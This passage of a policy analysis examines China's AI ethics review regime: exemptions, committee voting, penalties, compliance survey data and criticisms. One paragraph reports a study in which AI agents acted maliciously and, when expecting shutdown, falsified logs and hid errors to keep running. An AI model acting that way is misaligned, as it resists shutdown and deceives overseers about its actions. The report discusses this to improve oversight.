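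A listed project can skip re-examination if another regulator already covers its ethics. Article 34 of the 2023 Measures allows this where the state requires administrative approval or similar supervision that covers ethics. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures extends the exemption to registration and filing, and the areas it covers include deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI. MIIT's science and technology department said the aim is to lighten the burden on companies. The committee must still carry out its own review.

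It is uncertain whether filing an algorithm with CAC is enough for an exemption. Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a law firm's guide to the 2023 Measures, notes that providers of recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis already need a system for ethics review, and that having a working committee has become a vital criterion for companies filing an algorithm. But checking that a company has a committee does not check a particular project. 段 and colleagues think a filing could exempt an emotional companion service if ethics is among the conditions for that filing.

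The answer matters most for the second item on the list. CAC already requires filings from recommendation services that can influence or mobilise public opinion, according to another Han Kun guide, so a generous reading of Article 26 would exempt many of the systems this item covers. Even under that reading, a laboratory that has not launched a service might have no filing to rely on.

### Registration and follow-up

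An organisation registers its committee and any approved listed projects on MOST's national ethics platform. Each project entry includes the plan and the results of both reviews. The annual report covers the committee's work and the progress of listed projects. Unlisted projects don't need their own entries, so officials get only a partial view of AI research from the platform.

After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks. In follow-up reviews, the committee checks whether the team has kept to its plan and safeguards, and can suspend or stop the work. If the risks of a listed project change significantly, both the ethics review and the expert re-examination start again.

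### An invented example

Suppose a private company is building a system that chooses and adjusts drug treatment for hospital patients, and a doctor steps in only when the system raises an alarm. The project poses a risk to health, so it falls within the scope of ethics review, and it is too risky for the simplified procedure. It also fits the third item on the list.

Five of the company's seven committee members attend the meeting. Two-thirds of five is 3.33, so the project needs four votes, and two opponents can block it. If a sixth member attends, the project still needs four votes, so it can pass with two members opposed. If all seven attend, it needs five votes.

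The provincial authority then appoints a panel of five experts, and four must agree. Here the two-thirds requirement applies to the whole panel, not just those present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

If the committee accepts the application on 1 June, it should decide by 1 July. If the company applies for re-examination that day, the panel's answer is due by 31 July. The two ordinary time limits add up to 60 days, excluding preparation, revisions and extensions. The committee has no separate deadline for its final decision after the panel reports. If it approves the project on 31 July, the company has until 30 August to register it and should expect a follow-up review by the end of January.

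The company could make different choices along the way:

| Choice | Possible gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a service centre | No need to wait until it has recruited seven members | Outsiders see its algorithms and data plans, and it may still have to set up a committee |
| Have a doctor approve every treatment | The project may fall off the list, which saves up to 30 days and allows yearly follow-up | Doctors' time, slower treatment decisions and the risk that officials disagree |
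| Rely on another regulator's approval | No expert re-examination | The approval must cover ethics and may come too late to help during development |
| Ask to use a partner hospital's review | One first-stage review instead of two | It depends on the hospital's timetable and expertise, and re-examination still applies |
| Appeal against a demand for changes | A new decision within seven working days if the grounds are sufficient | Only three working days to prepare, and the same committee decides |

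Having a doctor approve every treatment could make the system safer and speed up its review. But neither rule defines "highly autonomous", and a doctor who accepts almost everything the system proposes adds little control. The company's own committee would decide whether the change takes the project off the list, and it may feel pressure to say yes. If officials later disagree, the company will have run a listed project without the required re-examination. Asking the provincial authority first would be prudent, though neither rule obliges the authority to answer.

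### Penalties

The main violations under the 2023 Measures are obtaining approval by fraud, forging approval documents, working without the required review or re-examination, going beyond what the committee approved, and obstructing a review. Committee members are also liable if they falsify materials, show favouritism or neglect their duties. Anyone may file a complaint.

Neither rule sets fines of its own. For penalties, Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures relies on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The draft named only the last. The other three mainly concern networks and data, so a company that skipped review but handled its data lawfully would probably face penalties under the science law, such as having its project stopped or being barred from state funding. Serious cases can also lead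 to civil or criminal liability under other laws.

The organisation normally investigates a violation first. If the organisation or its head is the suspect, the government body above it investigates instead. For a private company with no such body, the 2023 Measures assign the investigation to the provincial science and technology department, MOST's local counterpart. The 2026 AI Measures do not name a different investigator, so this rule appears to apply to AI projects too.

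### What moved from MOST to MIIT

The two texts show which tasks changed hands:

| Task | 2023 Measures | 2026 AI Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the rules | MOST (Article 55) | MIIT with other departments (Article 36) |
| Publishing the list for AI | MOST (Article 25) | MIIT and MOST with other departments (Article 21) |
| Leading AI ethics governance | No separate lead for AI | MIIT with other departments (Article 29) |
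| Guiding ethics supervision across all the sciences | MOST (Article 40) | MOST (Article 29) |
| Running the registration platform | MOST (Article 42) | Same platform, with data shared between MOST and other departments (Article 30) |

MOST no longer has sole control of the AI list, but it still has a say in it. It also still interprets the 2023 Measures, so an applicant may have to deal with both MOST and MIIT. For example, an applicant would ask MIIT whether a CAC filing replaces expert re-examination, and would ask MOST how to count the committee's votes.

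## How to judge whether the review works

The best figures available on how far institutions follow the rules come from a survey reported by Xia, Wang and Ge (2026) in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*. Chinese institutions were asked whether they had an ethics committee and how many people sat on it. The survey ran from May to July 2024, about six months after the 2023 Measures took effect, and produced 313 usable replies from 29 provincial-level regions.

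| Type of institution | Surveyed | With any ethics rules | With an ethics committee | Committees with fewer than 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 53 | 100% | 53 (100%) | 0 |
| Universities | 99 | 94.9% | 86 (86.9%) | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 86.1% | 56 (77.8%) | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 52.8% | 17 (19.1%) | 13 |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee of the required size. The ethics rules that companies did have mostly covered experiments on people or animals and generally left out risk assessment, emergencies and the review of a project from start to finish.

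A company needs a committee only if its research is ethically sensitive. Drug companies rely largely on the committees of the hospitals they work with, as Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) explain in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, a commentary on the 2023 Measures. The low number of company committees therefore doesn't prove that four companies in five were breaking the rules. Committee size is a clearer test of compliance, and 13 of the 17 company committees failed it.

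Every institution in the sample had held state grants for biomedical or health research, a field with a much longer history of ethics review, so the survey is weak evidence about AI companies. AI companies may well have done worse, though unlike drug companies, some of them file algorithms with CAC, which gives them another reason to set up a committee. The survey also predates the 2026 AI Measures.

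The answers are also self-reported, by the people in charge of ethics at each institution, and some look too good. Of the 89 companies, 84 said they actively assessed the risks of their research and 67 said they had a way to monitor ethical risks, but only 47 had any ethics rules. So at least 20 companies said they monitored ethical risks without having any such rules. The figures on committees deserve more trust, because a company can call almost anything monitoring.

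### AI companies and enforcement

Xia and colleagues give no separate figures for AI companies. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ethics review and committees were "almost a blank" at most companies in AI, big data and synthetic biology. They added that some institutions knew they needed a committee but deliberately avoided setting one up. They give no count for either claim, but the survey's results for companies make the first one easy to believe.

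Evidence on enforcement is even thinner. Neither paper gives the number of committees or AI projects on MOST's registration platform. Neither gives an example of an AI project that a committee rejected, or of an AI company that officials punished for skipping review. Such cases may exist, and MOST should be able to count at least some of them from its platform and the annual reports. But without published figures, outsiders can't tell good compliance from weak enforcement.

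In an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan described "classic Chinese regulation", in which the authorities write many rules, enforce them selectively and may one day stage a crackdown. He was talking about labels on AI-generated content. If officials treat ethics review the same way, a company could skip it for years without trouble and then face penalties after a scandal.

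### What has changed since April 2026

The draft of the 2026 AI Measures asked organisations to set up an ethics committee only "where conditions permit". The final text drops that phrase (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). A company whose research requires a committee can therefore no longer use a lack of money or staff as a reason not to set one up, although it can still send projects to a service centre.

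AI companies still lack technical methods, complete standards and tools for managing ethics, according to an official explainer in the newspaper 中国电子报. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), plan to write supporting standards. According to Concordia AI, these will cover risk assessment, committees, service centres, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. The Measures contain no thresholds or required tests, so the standards could make decisions more consistent if they include them.

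CAICT also wants to run a service centre. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that CAICT planned to speed up work on the centre in the second half of the year, and that the centre would review projects and advise companies. If both plans go ahead, CAICT will help write the standards, advise companies on how to meet them and decide whether they have.

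MIIT's pilot programme may produce the first substantial evidence on AI projects. The ministry chose provinces that already had national pilot zones for the AI industry, and asked each to nominate one or two cities. It announced the programme on 9 May 2026 and wanted the plans by 20 May. The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) lists what it was meant to deliver:

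- more than five technical standards based on the cities' experience
- a database of ethical risk cases, and software tools for review
- trials of a certificate for companies' AI ethics management
- at least three expert re-examinations organised by provincial authorities, with the lessons going into updates of the high-risk list.

Three is a low target. Re-examination has been compulsory for listed AI projects since December 2023, so a province with a large AI industry should have had plenty of cases. MIIT may have set the target low because few companies had come forward, or because six months is a short time.

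The cities now have to submit summary reports. MIIT promised publicity, favourable policies and funding to the regions that perform best, so cities have a reason to report many finished reviews and little reason to admit that a committee missed something. The reports will be most useful if they include how many projects reviewers sent back, why, and what the developers changed.

### How a review can fail

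A committee may approve whatever it receives. Zhou and colleagues report that in publicly funded research, tight application deadlines lead committees to approve proposals without properly examining them, and some of these projects don't get a proper review after they win funding either. A company committee can face the same pressure from a launch date, and most of its members may work for the company whose product they are judging. Approvals that cluster just before deadlines are a bad sign. A record with no rejections is harder to interpret, because developers may have fixed the problems before they applied. Asking for one project that the committee changed, with the design before and after, reveals more.

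Other committees lack the right people. Xia and colleagues found too few specialists in ethics, law and sociology on committees at universities, research institutes and companies. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, told China Science Daily in August 2026 that committees' abilities vary widely, and that one without an expert in the technology under review should at least hire an independent adviser. The membership list will usually show a gap. If the list looks fine, the written opinions may still show one. For example, a committee dominated by engineers might discuss accuracy and data security at length without asking who is harmed when the system is wrong.

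Ethics committees still need judgement when guidelines are detailed. The medical imaging guidelines of August 2026, for example, call for an algorithm's sensitivity and specificity to reach a suitable standard, according to Science and Technology Daily. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the algorithm detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Raising one often lowers the other, so a committee has to weigh missed tumours against false alarms.

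Zhou and colleagues write that institutions tend to value speed over quality and the initial review over later ones. Some institutions admitted to Xia and colleagues that they did not track projects to the end. An outsider can check whether a committee follows up by comparing the dates of its later reviews with the product's release history. If a company has released three major versions since approval and the committee has reviewed none of them, there has been no meaningful follow-up.

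Regular follow-up can still mislead reviewers if they trust records that the AI system can change. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a Chinese study summarised by Concordia AI, tested ten frontier models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The researchers put the agents in situations where only a malicious action would complete the task. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Reviewers who use logs to trace what an agent did should therefore check that the agent can't edit them.

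A risky project may also never reach the experts, because the organisation itself decides whether a project belongs on the re-examination list. Zhou and colleagues call it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report such projects, because some will evade review and others will overlook the requirement. They also expect standards to vary between expert panels. A company that sells an AI companion but has neither registered a listed project nor claimed an exemption would be worth questioning.

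The exemption can leave a gap if a filing with CAC replaces expert re-examination, because a chatbot can avoid every banned topic and still make a lonely user dependent on it. CAC does check what models say. After talking to Chinese entrepreneurs in 2024, Sheehan told Colville that the regulator was "very, very hands-on", constantly testing models and adjusting what counted as unacceptable content.

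Rules issued by CAC and four other agencies in April 2026 have narrowed the gap for AI companions. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. They also require providers to step in when a user is in danger, for example from suicidal thoughts, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had also required a person to take over the conversation. A company that relies on a filing should be able to show which ethical risks the regulator examined. If it can show only content tests, its own committee may be the only body that has considered the other risks.

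### Criticisms and replies

Some critics doubt that Chinese ethics documents mean much while the state uses AI for repression. Angshuman Kaushik made this case about the 2021 Norms in a report edited by Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues (2022), pointing to facial recognition that tracks Uyghurs and emotion-detection software used on them in Xinjiang. Kaushik also found the Norms vague and full of ideals easy to prescribe but very hard to put into practice. Part of the complaint about drafting seems to come from a bad translation. Kaushik quotes an instruction to officials to "rush for quick success", but the instruction in the Chinese text is not to do so.

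Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, argues that dismissing such documents as a "fig leaf" for human rights abuses, though tempting, would mean missing rules that affect companies in China and AI development elsewhere. This is a good reason to study the documents, but it doesn't answer Kaushik's point about surveillance. Under the Norms, officials should respect privacy and dignity, but the Norms don't bind the police. Evidence that an ethics committee had stopped or changed a police surveillance project would be a much better reply, and Sheehan offers none.

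A related worry is that ethics review is itself a tool of political control. The re-examination list includes systems that can mobilise public opinion, and CSET describes the draft AI rules as partly a check that technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The wording allows that use, but it could also cover a network of bots that deceives voters or investors, which many democracies would want to examine too. The worry would be justified if the experts asked only whether a system spreads views the Party dislikes, and not whether it manipulates people. The exemption for filings may leave many of these systems to CAC. Ethics committees would then do little of the political policing, but experts would also see fewer of the systems most able to manipulate people.

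A more recent criticism is that Chinese regulators worry far more about content than about AI escaping human control. Alvin Wang Graylin heard this from contacts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, as he reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). He found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make the problem worse by leaving less computing power for safety tests, though Chinese developers have an obvious interest in making that argument.

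Paul Triolo attended the same conference and was more hopeful. He thinks Chinese thinking on safety has changed a great deal in a year, and describes a growing network of institutes that can test advanced models, especially the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release. Both accounts can be true, because researchers can take a risk seriously while companies do only what the rules require. Regulators may be paying more attention too. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

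Graylin's criticism still applies to ethics review. The 2026 AI Measures don't require tests for deception or resistance to shutdown. The re-examination list covers autonomous systems only in particular risky settings, so it might not include a general-purpose model still in the laboratory, even if that model is the most capable system its developer has ever trained.

MOST has a better record on these safety issues than the criticism suggests. Sheehan told Colville that before ChatGPT it was the only part of the Chinese government to refer to them, including loss of human control. But it had little power to act on them. In 2022 Sheehan called its approach the lightest of the three then emerging in China, because it relied on companies to supervise themselves. He thought this did not fit Beijing's increasingly hands-on treatment of technology companies and might limit the ministry's impact.

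The ministry's non-binding guidance has given useful warning of binding rules. In July 2021 it published guidelines that called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal review committees. By December 2023, committees were compulsory for sensitive research. Under the Norms of September 2021, people should be able to stop an AI system at any time, and since 2026 reviewers have had to consider whether users can intervene. The later requirement is weaker, but a developer who had followed the Norms would already have met it.
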